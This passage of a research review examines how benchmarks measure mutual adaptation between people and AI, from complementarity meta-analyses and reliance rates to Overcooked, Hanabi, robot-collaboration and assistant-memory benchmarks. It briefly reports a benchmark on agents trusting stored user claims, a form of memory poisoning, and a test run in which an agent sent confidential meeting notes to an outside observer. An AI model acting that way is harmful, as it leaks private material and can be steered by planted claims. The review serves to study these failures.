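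The same team later repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Pairs again did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone ($g$ = −0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 effect sizes because most of the experiments didn't test the AI alone. Complementarity was higher where people and AI handled different parts of the task (p = 0.031), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also state that their estimates do not establish effects on longer-term outcomes such as learning.

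Most of this evidence comes from people who had barely begun to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, and no feedback on which answers were right, and the median number of trials was 30. Ten papers included conditions with feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over the trials.

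Complementarity averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither average is clearly different from zero, and the evidence that they differ from each other is tentative. The gap was larger in studies where the AI explained its advice, where complementarity averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap.

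Berger and colleagues argue that the literature underestimates what people and AI can achieve together. That is plausible, but practice could raise or lower complementarity. It could rise if people learn when to overrule the AI, or fall if they get better at the task alone, as the fact-checkers did, and need the AI less. In three studies with data on individual trials, people learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Following the AI more often helps only up to a point, because someone who always follows it gets exactly the AI's score, and complementarity is then zero. An average over 30 trials cannot show which of these changes would have the larger effect over ten weeks.

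### Reading the curve

A simple learning curve has the form

$$P_t = S + G\,(1 - e^{-\rho(t-1)}).$$

The pair's score starts at $S$ and can rise by up to $G$ points, approaching the plateau $S + G$ at a speed set by $\rho$. *Position* (2026) uses the same exponential curve to model how people learn to work with AI, with a separate $\rho$ for each person.

The start level reflects what both partners bring to the first session, such as the assistant's general ability and the analyst's experience with similar tools. The slope shows how fast the pair improves, though not which partner is changing. A plateau suggests that the pair can't improve further with its current way of working.

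Two pairs can finish with the same score after improving at very different rates. Suppose one pair scores 68, 74 and 79 in its first three sessions and 82 in each of the other seven, while another starts at 50 and climbs steadily to 82 in session 10. The first pair averages 79.5 over the ten sessions and the second only 66, but the second is still improving and might be ahead by session 12. The first pair is clearly better for a two-month project, but we'd want to see more sessions before choosing a pair for a two-year one.

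A flat stretch may also be temporary. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), learning a complex activity can include a plateau midway, while the learner searches for a new strategy. A study that ended during this plateau could wrongly conclude that the pair had reached its limit.

Scoring can also change the shape of the learning curve. If a pair's errors fall by a quarter each session, from 40 to 30, 22.5 and about 17, the improvement is greatest at the start. If the benchmark records only whether the pair made fewer than 20 errors, the same pair fails three times and then passes, so it appears to have learned nothing until session 4.

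The fitted curve can mislead in the same way. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) compared people assembling a product over 12 cycles with full, partial or no guidance. On a logarithmic scale, the estimated slopes were 0.17, 0.07 and 0.21, respectively. A logarithmic curve always flattens, whatever the data, and a joint test found no significant difference between the three slopes (p = 0.20), so the low slope for partial guidance doesn't establish that this group had hit a plateau. People without guidance started lower and were catching up with the partial-guidance group by cycle 12, but the data don't show whether they would have overtaken it.

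An average across pairs can hide differences in how they change. If half the pairs gain 20 points and the other half lose 10, the average rises by 5, although no pair changed by that amount. Estimating a separate slope for each pair requires many pairs, and extra observations of the same few people are a poor substitute. *The Convention Gap* (2026) had 1,376 observations of people playing a cooperative card game with AI partners, but from only 10 participants. The statistical model failed the paper's reliability checks, so the paper reports no slope for the participants.

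Solo tests may not predict which pairs will do well. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people with better theory of mind (the ability to infer what others think and want) performed better with AI but not alone. They also got better responses from the AI, while people with higher solo ability did not. These findings are correlational, but they are a reason to match participants across groups on more than solo scores.

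### Reliance is two rates

Complementarity depends partly on whether people take the right advice. Suppose the assistant flags figures in the report as wrong and is right 90% of the time, and the analyst decides whether to change them. Her reliance is appropriate if she accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. How often she does each is a separate rate, and one can rise while the other falls.

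| | Session 1 | Session 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice she accepts | 60% | 90% |
| Wrong advice she rejects | 60% | 30% |
| All advice she handles correctly | 60% | 84% |

The combined figure improves by 24 points while she catches half as many of the assistant's mistakes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without them (40.0%). The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

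Agreement on its own is even less informative. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5% of people's conversational behaviour. That could reflect growing overreliance, as the paper suggests, or justified trust. To tell which, researchers would have to know whether the AI was right each time people agreed with it.

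They would also need to know what the person thought beforehand. If the analyst had already spotted the wrong figure, her accepting the advice shows only that the two agreed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 recorded a decision before the advice and another after it. This allows two stricter measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

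$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

Asking people to commit to a first answer makes them think harder than they otherwise might. In a long study, it would be safer to ask for one on only a random sample of items, so that giving a first answer does not become a habit that changes the person.

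Raees and Papangelis also note that few studies follow reliance over time. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) shows why it is worth doing. Some experts used an AI that withheld its advice for part of the study, while others received advice throughout. After a wrong first answer, acceptance of helpful advice rose from 60.6% to 67.2% in the first group and fell from 56.7% to 41.4% in the second. Most of the final gap came from the decline among experts who received constant advice, but comparing only the final rates could make it seem that withholding advice had made people much more receptive. The study cannot show whether experts became better or worse at rejecting bad advice, because when their first answer was right, the AI recommended another acceptable option, so they never needed to reject it.

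Measuring how well a person rejects wrong suggestions gets harder as the AI improves. If the assistant makes 20 suggestions per session and 95% are right, the analyst sees about one mistake per session. The remaining mistakes may also be subtler, so her rejection rate could fall even though she is as careful as before. Researchers can plant errors of known difficulty, but she may come to distrust the assistant if she notices too many. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) also points out that good reliance over time does not show that a person can still reason as well without the AI.

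### Recovery after a planned change

Pairs that score equally well under stable conditions may cope very differently with change. A benchmark can schedule a change, such as the company replacing the analyst's report template in week five, and measure how far the score drops, how many sessions the pair needs to return to its earlier level, and where the score settles. If the score is 80 before the change and 66, 74 and 79 in the next three sessions, the pair loses 14 points at first and is within a point of its old level by the third session.

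Some pairs should keep the old template, because scores might have shifted in week five even without the change. New pairs should start with the new one. If the new pairs score 70 straight away, the experienced pair's 66 suggests that its old habits are lowering its score. If they score 55, the new template is harder and experience still helps.

Urmi and Baten (2026), in *Strategic Adaptation Under Contextual Change*, built a testbed around a planned change, though without an AI partner. Fifty pairs of people, one playing an employer and the other a job candidate, negotiated salary, bonus, stock options and vacation days by chat over six rounds. Each person had an outside option, initially worth 35 points, that they would receive if the pair reached no deal. After round 3, one randomly chosen member of each pair learned that their option was now worth 50, but the other member was not told.

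Afterwards, the share of positional behaviour, in which people press their own advantage, rose by 10 percentage points, and the share of neutral behaviour fell by 15. People also switched between styles less often. Those who became more positional felt less rapport with their partner, after adjusting for how well they had done in the deal. A benchmark that scored only the agreement would not have detected these changes.

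The testbed compares the three rounds before the change with the three rounds after as blocks, so it captures the shift but does not measure recovery. Every pair also got the change at the same point, so the approaching deadline might have caused some of the hardening. Urmi and Baten also report that people who were already positional shifted less and cooperative people shifted more. Chance could produce part of that pattern, because people with unusually high or low scores in one block tend to score closer to average in the next. Adding pairs that don't get the change, for comparison, would help with both problems. Adapting the design to a person and an AI would also mean running it over several sessions and scoring each round separately.

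### Minimum requirements for a benchmark of the whole loop

Moghaddam and Alipour found almost no benchmark that tests whether adaptation improves complementarity over time. They propose that one would need, at a minimum:

- repeated episodes with the same partners;
- complementarity in each episode, relative to the better solo performer;
- trajectories of appropriate reliance instead of a single final value;
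- for groups, trajectories of the group's state together with individual outcomes.

Their example of the last item is a factory aisle shared by workers and robots, where they would track congestion, how waiting time is divided between people and machines, and whether a worker in their second week gets faster.

Repeated episodes are essential, but the list does not say how many are needed or require more than one session. A study could meet the list's requirements in an afternoon and miss any changes that happen overnight or over months.

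Measuring complementarity in every episode takes the most work. The analyst can't write the same report alone and then with the assistant, because the first attempt would help with the second, so researchers need matched tasks. Frequent solo tests also give her practice, which may preserve skills she would otherwise lose. A workable compromise is to test the AI's snapshot alone after every session, which takes little work, and the person alone in perhaps sessions 1, 5 and 10. A comparison group that skips the middle solo test would show whether that test changes the trajectory.

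Reliance trajectories suit tasks in which advice is right or wrong. They are harder to define when a writing assistant proposes one of several good openings. A benchmark for writing assistants might have to restrict this measure to factual suggestions.

The list's largest omission is that nothing on it requires the AI to adapt. Someone who practised for ten sessions with a frozen AI could show rising complementarity and improving reliance, and the benchmark would score this one-way adaptation as highly as mutual adaptation. To distinguish the two, the benchmark would also need saved snapshots and a group working with a frozen AI.

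## What do cooperative games and robot tasks measure?

Researchers can follow both partners much more easily in a game than in office work. An episode can take less than a minute, the rules determine the score, and researchers can copy or freeze the AI at any time. Much of the research on coordination between people and AI therefore uses two games, Overcooked and Hanabi.

In Overcooked, two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They fetch onions, put them in a pot, plate the soup and carry it to a serving counter. Both earn the same reward for each dish. Each cook can see the whole kitchen, but the cooks can't talk to each other.

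Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team must play each colour's cards in ascending order, so players depend on a limited number of hints from teammates about their own cards. A perfect game scores 25. In the research version, a third mistake usually ends the game with a score of zero.

### How two competent partners can fail together

Suppose Alice and Bob are cooks on opposite sides of a counter. They can make a tomato salad or a lettuce salad, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side. They have to choose at the same time. The table shows the points they both get.

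| | Bob starts the tomato salad | Bob starts the lettuce salad |
|---|---|---|
| Alice starts the tomato salad | 2 | 0 |
| Alice starts the lettuce salad | 0 | 2 |

The two salads are equally good, and a cook who always makes tomato salad is competent. But if that cook is paired with one who always makes lettuce salad, they score nothing. "Always tomato" and "always lettuce" are conventions, ways to coordinate that work only if both partners follow the same one. Hanabi has many more. One group of players might use a hint about a single card to mean "play this now", while another uses the same hint to mean "don't throw this away".

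AI agents that train together also pick up conventions, but this isn't visible in their scores with their own partners. Researchers usually check for it with a partner-swap test, called cross-play when both partners are trained agents. They might train ten pairs separately and then mix them. If five pairs have settled on tomato and five on lettuce, every pair scores 2 with its own partner. But each agent shares its convention with only four of the nine other pairs, so the average score with new partners falls to about 0.9.

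### Why scores fall after a swap

A drop in score after partners are swapped does not prove that they had different conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. There are twice as many bulbs as buttons. Odd-numbered bulbs always mean one animal and even-numbered bulbs the other, so Bob can always identify the animal from the bulb, whichever button Alice prefers. But agents trained in pairs failed with new partners, because each Bob had seen only the few bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

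Gessler and colleagues suspected much the same was happening in Overcooked. They trained ten agents in each of the game's five original kitchens, pairing each agent only with a copy of itself. The agents did as well with each other as with their own copies in two kitchens, but much worse with each other in the other three.

The researchers then trained ten more agents per kitchen in the same way, except that they started the training episodes from situations collected in games between all possible pairings. Each agent still played only with its own copy, but it now practised in situations that other agents' habits had produced.

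| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own copy | Ordinary training: other agents | Varied starts: own copy | Varied starts: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Scores with other agents roughly doubled in two of these kitchens, and none of the pairings failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game poses little real coordination challenge, since most kitchens have few alternative conventions and both cooks can see everything. Their conclusion is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. But 71 of the original 118 points remained in Coordination Ring, and 44 of 104 in Counter Circuit. These gaps may come from situations that the agents still hadn't practised, or from real differences in convention.

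The finding affects how to interpret studies with people. Gessler and colleagues tested the agents that an earlier team had released and found that even in the simplest kitchen, they got stuck when a person put plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up an onion and putting it down again. Anyone who plays with such an agent for an hour will probably learn to keep the counters clear. Their joint score will rise, but only because the person has learned to work around a fault in an AI that does not learn.

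OvercookedV2 is a new version of the game that makes coordination matter. Cooks see only the area around them, the required recipe changes, and in some kitchens only one cook can see the current recipe. In the kitchens most relevant to mutual adaptation, the cooks have no shared signal for the recipe but learn whether each delivery was correct. No fixed way of playing works with every partner in these kitchens, so two strangers have to agree on a signal as they play. For example, they could come to use an onion on the middle counter to mean the first recipe.

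None of the four training methods that Gessler and colleagues tried could do this. In the simpler of these kitchens, agents with ordinary training scored 145 with their own copies and −81 with other agents. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points. Training with varied starts raised the score with other agents only to −55. These kitchens test whether partners can create a convention within one episode, but not whether they would still use it the next day.

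### Stand-ins for human Hanabi players

Testing Hanabi agents with people is slow and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built programs to replace human players. They started with 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website for Hanabi enthusiasts and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move from the game so far. The result is a behavioural clone, a program that imitates the moves in its data.

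Clones play badly once a game leaves familiar territory. When two copies of a clone played together, they scored zero in 11% to 18% of games, and in the three-player game this rose to between 66% and 76%. The researchers therefore trained the clones further by letting them play with copies of themselves, while penalising them for drifting away from human play. The quantity they minimised was

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}} + \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}).$$

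Here $L_{\text{game}}$ is a loss that falls as the program learns to score better, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the program's move probabilities have shifted from the clone's, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The program could invent conventions that no human uses if $\lambda = 0$, and would remain a clone if $\lambda = 1$.

The finished human proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games and averaged about 23 points in the two-player game. In games they had not seen, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones' did. This is a strict test, because several moves are often reasonable. The human move was among the proxies' top four choices 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints at about the same rate as people.

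Anyone testing an agent registers in advance and gets 1,000 games with the proxies, which the researchers keep on their own server so that nobody can train against them. In the first results, the best two-player agent averaged 21.0. It had learned without human games, using a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The language model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 5.4 without help and 9.9 when its instructions described the website's conventions. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games and is now an old model, but the difference between its two scores shows how much a score can depend on knowing the partner's conventions.

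The proxies lack most of what a study of mutual adaptation would need. They react within a game, since each move depends on everything that has happened so far, including surprising moves by the partner, but they carry nothing over to the next game. A person would have changed their play after 50 games with the same odd partner. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore describe the adaptation in their challenge as one-sided. The proxies' games also all come from one community with shared conventions, and the researchers had not yet tested the proxies in games with people.

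Contests with real people have also avoided repeated play. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) describes a contest in which 21 people played two games with each of seven agents, and the agents began every game with no knowledge of earlier ones. The winning agent averaged 16.5 points.

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents did better than human experts at playing with a range of unfamiliar partners. The experts, who had each played for more than 500 hours, had a clear lead when they played with other experts, although the groups were small. The paper notes that many advanced players mostly play with people they know, so that they can discuss and improve their strategies after a game. This is long-term mutual adaptation, which a test with strangers excludes by design.

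### A robot that decides whether to insist

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way for a robot to work out whether it or its human partner should give way when they disagree. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) explains the model with the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces either the door or the room. Facing the door is better because the robot's sensors can then detect the exit, but the person may not know this and may start turning the table the other way.

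In the model, a mode is a way of doing the task. The person infers the robot's mode from only its last $k$ actions (the "bounded memory"). If that mode differs from their own, they switch to it with probability $\alpha$, called their adaptability, and otherwise keep their own.

The robot cannot observe $\alpha$, so it starts with a guess and updates it. Suppose it considers two kinds of people equally likely, one with $\alpha = 0.9$ and the other with $\alpha = 0.1$. It turns the table its own way, and the person resists. The probability that this person is the adaptable kind falls to

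$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1.$$

After a second refusal, it is about 0.01. The robot chooses actions that maximise expected reward given this belief, so it keeps insisting with people who seem adaptable and gives in to the others. Giving in also helps because people in pilot studies lost trust in a robot that never gave in.

In an experiment with 69 people, participants were more likely to adopt the robot's strategy when it used this model than after cross-training, in which person and robot practise by swapping roles (p = 0.036). They also trusted it more than a robot that pursued the best strategy regardless of how adaptable they were (p = 0.048). *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) explains that mutual adaptation worked better than adaptation by the robot alone because many people were willing to follow the robot.

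The 2017 experiment, which took place online, also let the robot speak. 60% of participants switched to the robot's strategy when it could only act, and all of them did when it could also give instructions such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". Participants trusted the robot about equally in both conditions. Having the robot say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" did not have a similar effect, because participants doubted that it was true. How much adaptation a testbed records therefore depends on how the partners can communicate, and results from games without speech may not apply to assistants that can tell users what to do.

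In these experiments, the person's resistance changes what the robot does, and the robot's insistence changes what the person does. But the adaptation is small, because the robot chooses between strategies it already has and the person switches once or not at all. The model also treats $\alpha$ as fixed throughout the task, which is reasonable for carrying one table. Over months, people who followed the robot and found it was right would probably follow it sooner, and people it had misled would resist longer. A long study could estimate $\alpha$ in each session and report how it changes.

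### Training against partners that adapt

An agent trained only with fixed partners cannot learn how its behaviour changes theirs. Two adaptive agents trained together can learn this, but they tend to develop private conventions. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) proposes nested training to avoid this problem.

Their kitchen is a version of Overcooked with three salads. Each salad needs an ingredient from both sides of a divider that neither cook can cross, and the pair has 40 time steps to deliver one. The researchers begin with level-0 cooks, simple programs that each make one particular salad whatever the partner does. They train level-1 cooks alongside these programs, then freeze the level-1 cooks and train the level-2 cook, NestRL, alongside them.

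The level-1 and level-2 cooks learned different roles. Level-1 cooks trained with a fixed partner, so they learned to wait until they could see which salad it was making, and they committed to a salad after it did in 85.5% of episodes. The level-2 cook trained with partners that wait, so it learned to go first, which it did in about 80% of episodes. Agents trained only with fixed partners went first in 23% to 46% of episodes. When two of these agents are paired, each may wait for the other, and no salad gets made.

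NestRL delivered a salad in 82% of episodes with level-1 partners it had not trained with, compared with 63% for the same network trained with level-0 cooks. Nested training also improved all five existing methods to which the researchers applied it, three of them by a statistically significant amount in a comparison across partners. One rose from 35% to 92%, well above NestRL. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the choice of training partners rather than the design of the network.

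In a harder version with six salads, each partner could make only two, and NestRL had to find out which. It often picked up one ingredient and held it. Partners reacted after a median of 12 steps if they could use the ingredient and 29 if they could not. NestRL succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for methods that had trained with fixed partners.

#### What the theorem assumes

Biswas and colleagues also prove that nested training cannot produce what they call signalling conventions. These are ways of coordinating that rely on some arbitrary behaviour unrelated to the task, such as circling twice before fetching a tomato, and that fail with every partner who coordinates differently. The proof makes three assumptions:

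- The level-0 cooks contain no signalling conventions.
- At each level, the learner finds the best possible policy for a partner drawn at random from at least two lower-level ones, and some single policy exists that coordinates perfectly with all of them.
- The lower-level partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

No level-0 cook uses a private signal, and the level-1 cook coordinates perfectly with all of them. It could not do this if it relied on such a signal, so the level-1 cook does not rely on one either. The same reasoning then applies to level 2.

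The theorem follows mostly from the definition, which makes signalling conventions incompatible with everything else. The second assumption is also an idealisation, since real training stops short of the best policy. The theorem does not show how well the agent will do with people, who are not part of the hierarchy and may bring their own conventions.

For comparison, Biswas and colleagues trained nine pairs of agents, with both partners learning at the same time. These co-trained agents succeeded in 100% of episodes with their own partners and in 18.75% with new ones. The agents with nested training lost only 5 to 28 percentage points when they switched to new partners. Co-trained agents from different pairs often failed together even when they had settled on the same salad, which Biswas and colleagues interpret as evidence that the original partners had developed private signals.

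It could also be the problem that Gessler and colleagues found, where agents with compatible habits fail because a new partner's timing or movements put them in situations they have never practised. Starting the co-trained agents' episodes from varied situations would help separate the two explanations. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of nested training, because its agents met new partners that had learned to follow any of the three salads, whereas the co-trained agents seem to have met partners as rigid as they were.

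#### Ten episodes with each agent

Biswas and colleagues then recruited 25 people online. Each person played two rounds of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE, an existing method that had trained with fixed partners. The pairs delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Within a round, deliveries became more frequent with NestRL but stayed about level with PACE, and the two slopes differed significantly (p = 0.008). People also rated NestRL more adaptive, at 4.42 against 2.56 on a seven-point scale.

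The rising success rate is consistent with mutual adaptation, but it does not show which side adapted. Biswas and colleagues attribute it to the robot adapting to the person. Since NestRL had learned to lead, people may instead have learned to follow it. General practice is a less likely explanation, because the same people did not improve with PACE. To test this, researchers could erase NestRL's record of the round for half the participants just before the fifth episode. The improvement came from the agent's adaptation if deliveries then dropped to the level of the first episode, and from the person's if they stayed high.

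Whichever side it was, the study can only show short-term adaptation. An episode lasted at most 40 seconds, so nobody spent more than seven minutes playing with either agent. NestRL's network did not change during the study, and its information about a person came from a record of at most five episodes. Nobody came back on another day, so the study cannot show whether a pair would have kept its way of working overnight. The brain-interface users in the experiment by Abu-Rmileh and colleagues did not keep theirs. The study was also much shorter than the training of the two Cybathlon racers, which took months.

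### Why no learner can cooperate with everyone

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no agent can learn to work with every partner, regardless of how the partner adapts. Such an agent might have gotten past these limits. The paper's first example extends the salad game by letting Bob make a plain soup by himself, which earns both players 1 point whatever Alice does.

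| | Bob: tomato salad | Bob: lettuce salad | Bob: soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: tomato salad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice: lettuce salad | 0 | 2 | 1 |

They play this game repeatedly. One possible Bob makes tomato salad until Alice first chooses lettuce, then makes soup forever. Another makes lettuce salad until she first chooses tomato, then also makes soup forever. Alice could average 2 points with either Bob if she knew which one she had, but she has to make her first choice without knowing, and she can't undo a wrong one. The best she can do is toss a coin, which gives her an expected average of 1.5 points.

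One might object that no cooperative partner is so unforgiving. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore prove their main result for partners who always forgive. Whatever has happened before, if Alice commits to one option for good, her long-run average will be the same as if she had chosen it from the start. The game now has $N$ options, and both players get 1 point if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. For any way of learning that Alice might use, there is a forgiving Bob with whom her long-run average falls short of the best single option by at least

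$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With ten options, that is a loss of about 0.32 out of a possible 1.

Bob's strategy in the proof depends on whether Alice eventually settles on one option. If she does, Bob can choose at random until she has almost certainly settled, then cooperate only on an option she probably gave up. If she never stops trying things out, Bob can estimate how long she will stick with her current option and wait slightly longer than that before joining her, so she always leaves too early. If Alice mixes the two approaches, Bob can combine both strategies.

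This Bob is built to defeat one particular Alice, and a real colleague is unlikely to behave like him. The game also goes on forever, and against some mixed strategies no computer could carry out Bob's calculation. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with all computable, forgiving partners. So the result means that any guarantee of cooperation has to rest on some assumption about how people adapt, not that AI cannot cooperate with people who do. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest, as one option, assuming that partners reason about each other only to a limited depth, and NestRL implements this idea with its levels.

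#### Declaring the partners

A benchmark claim such as "this agent works well with adaptive partners" is therefore incomplete unless the designers state where the partners came from, which conventions they know, how they respond to the agent and what they remember between episodes. This applies whether the partners are trained agents, language models playing users or human volunteers.

The choice of partners can reverse a ranking. Biswas and colleagues also tested the language model GPT-6.1, which had not trained on their kitchen and chose from a menu of actions such as chopping and delivering. With level-0 cooks, it succeeded every time. With level-1 cooks who could make any salad, it succeeded in 89% of episodes, compared with NestRL's 82%. With partners who could make only some of the salads, its success rate fell to 33%, compared with NestRL's 77%. That 33% is an average across episodes,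 and the model's success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth.

The choice of partners from within a population also matters. *Assistax* (Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated testbed in which a robot arm helps a person with one of five tasks: scratching an itch, brushing teeth, eating, washing in bed or lifting a weak arm. The simulated people can move an arm or their head to help, and they differ in their disabilities and in how much force, speed and repeated contact they prefer. The researchers created 630 of them for each task by training them alongside robots, then froze them.

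In the main test, a robot trained with five of these people and was then tested with the other 625. The researchers made the test hard on purpose by choosing the five who cared most about speed. The robot did clearly worse with the new people, almost entirely because it handled their preferences badly. The gap was much smaller when the researchers chose the training partners at random or used more of them. If a benchmark reported only the size of the gap, readers couldn't tell whether it came from a poor robot or a difficult selection of partners.

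Assistax also gives the robot each person's preferences as part of its input, so the robot doesn't have to discover them. The simulated people never change their minds, whereas real patients might come to accept a firmer touch after a month, or learn to hold still at the right moment. Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents do not capture the full complexity of human behaviour. In a test of mutual adaptation, the partners would also have to keep learning as the robot learns, and the declaration would have to cover how they learn.

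## What do benchmarks for language-model assistants measure?

Benchmarks for language-model assistants use tasks such as writing, planning trips and analysing data, which are much closer to the analyst's work than cooking games are. Most test whether the assistant remembers its user, follows the user's preferences or produces better work with a person than alone. None of the main benchmarks measures how the person and the AI change in response to each other, though several measure part of this.

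### Remembering facts and using them

The simplest memory tests ask an assistant questions about earlier conversations. The analyst's assistant might answer correctly that she wants the totals first, but still put them on the second page of its next draft. *Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues) and *Momento* (2026) therefore score what an agent does with information from earlier sessions, such as which tool it chooses.

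An assistant can also remember something that was never agreed. If it suggests leaving out the workings, gets no reply from the analyst, and saves "no workings" as a standing instruction, it is following a convention she never accepted. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks check what the user said or prefers, but not whether the user and the assistant agreed on it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use 1,600 tasks to test for a related fault, where an agent may write down a user's claim and treat the note as trustworthy in a later chat. A change in the assistant's notes therefore shows that it has adapted, but the change may not be an improvement.

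*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measures how much stored memory improves an agent's later work. It contains 204 episodes grouped into 26 series of tasks. Each episode starts with an empty context, so only stored information carries over. In one series, an early episode establishes that outside observers may appear in a meeting's summary but must not receive the original notes. Later, the agent has to share the notes of another meeting with the right people. In one run, the agent never checked its memory and sent the notes to an observer.

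The agent attempts each later episode both with and without access to what it stored earlier. The prompt, tools and grading are the same. For a series $f$, the gain from memory is

$$\Delta_f = S_f^{\text{with}} - S_f^{\text{without}},$$

where the scores $S$ run from 0 to 1. Further episodes with distracting or outdated records check that the agent isn't succeeding by a shortcut. Seven models, all running in the same agent software, gained between 0.13 and 0.24 on average. GPT-5.4 gained the most, rising from 0.51 to 0.75. It improved by 0.37 on recalling facts and 0.34 on replacing outdated information, but by only 0.07 on looking up stored information at the right moment.

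As with complementarity, this gain can grow because the baseline has fallen. When Xue and colleagues required one agent to check its memory before acting on tasks that depended on it, the agent's score with memory fell from 0.66 to 0.55. Its score without memory fell even more, so the gain rose from 0.13 to 0.17.

Memory may also help less when a task doesn't depend on it. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested memory on 111 programming tasks from 90 software projects, again with matched runs. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system, the agent did no better with memory than without it. These results may differ from those of PAST-Bench because an agent can often work out a repair from the code itself, whereas PAST-Bench tasks depend on something the agent was told earlier.

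In the four-cell design, PAST-Bench compares the first snapshot with the adapted AI while a script plays the person. This isolates the AI's side well, but the script can't learn. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) adds change on the user's side. Over 25 sessions, the user's circumstances change, and the right procedure changes with them. But these changes are built into the benchmark. Like the company's new template in week five, they are outside events that the AI must adapt to, not responses to the AI.

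### Simulated users whose preferences stay fixed

*MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the script with simulated users who can hold a conversation. Each of 100 users has a personality and three preferences, such as short answers or several options to choose from. A user works with the same agent for 20 sessions, each on a new problem in mathematics, logic, medicine or general knowledge. Each user does this once for each of five sets of problems, for a total of 10,000 sessions per agent.

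Only the user can see the problem, so the agent has to ask about it. The user keeps a private draft answer and updates it when the agent's reply is helpful and follows their preferences. If a reply violates a preference, the user ignores its content and tells the agent what they want. The benchmark scores whether the final draft is correct, how often the user had to enforce a preference, and how long the conversation was.

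After each session, the agent writes down what it learned about the user's preferences and merges this with its earlier notes. It reads the notes at the start of the next session, and a language model picks out the relevant parts at each turn. These were the average results for the model Llama-3.3-70B. Mem0 is an existing memory system that stores mostly facts from the conversation.

| | No memory | Mem0 | Notes on preferences |
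|---|---|---|---|
| Correct final drafts | 41.8% | 43.3% | 46.4% |
| Times the user enforced a preference, per session | 2.98 | 2.19 | 1.96 |
| Conversation length | 15.96 | 15.06 | 14.53 |

The benefits grew fastest in the first five sessions and depended on the quality of the notes. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved 1.0 percentage point fewer problems with memory than without it. After Mehri and colleagues trained it to write more complete notes, it solved 3.4 percentage points more with memory than without it.

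The improvement in correct drafts is partly due to a rule that the simulated user learns nothing from a correct explanation in the wrong style, although a real person would usually learn something. Mehri and colleagues chose this rule to isolate how well agents follow preferences, and they acknowledge that real users may behave differently. The result shows that the agents learned preferences, but it probably overstates how much this would help people solve problems.

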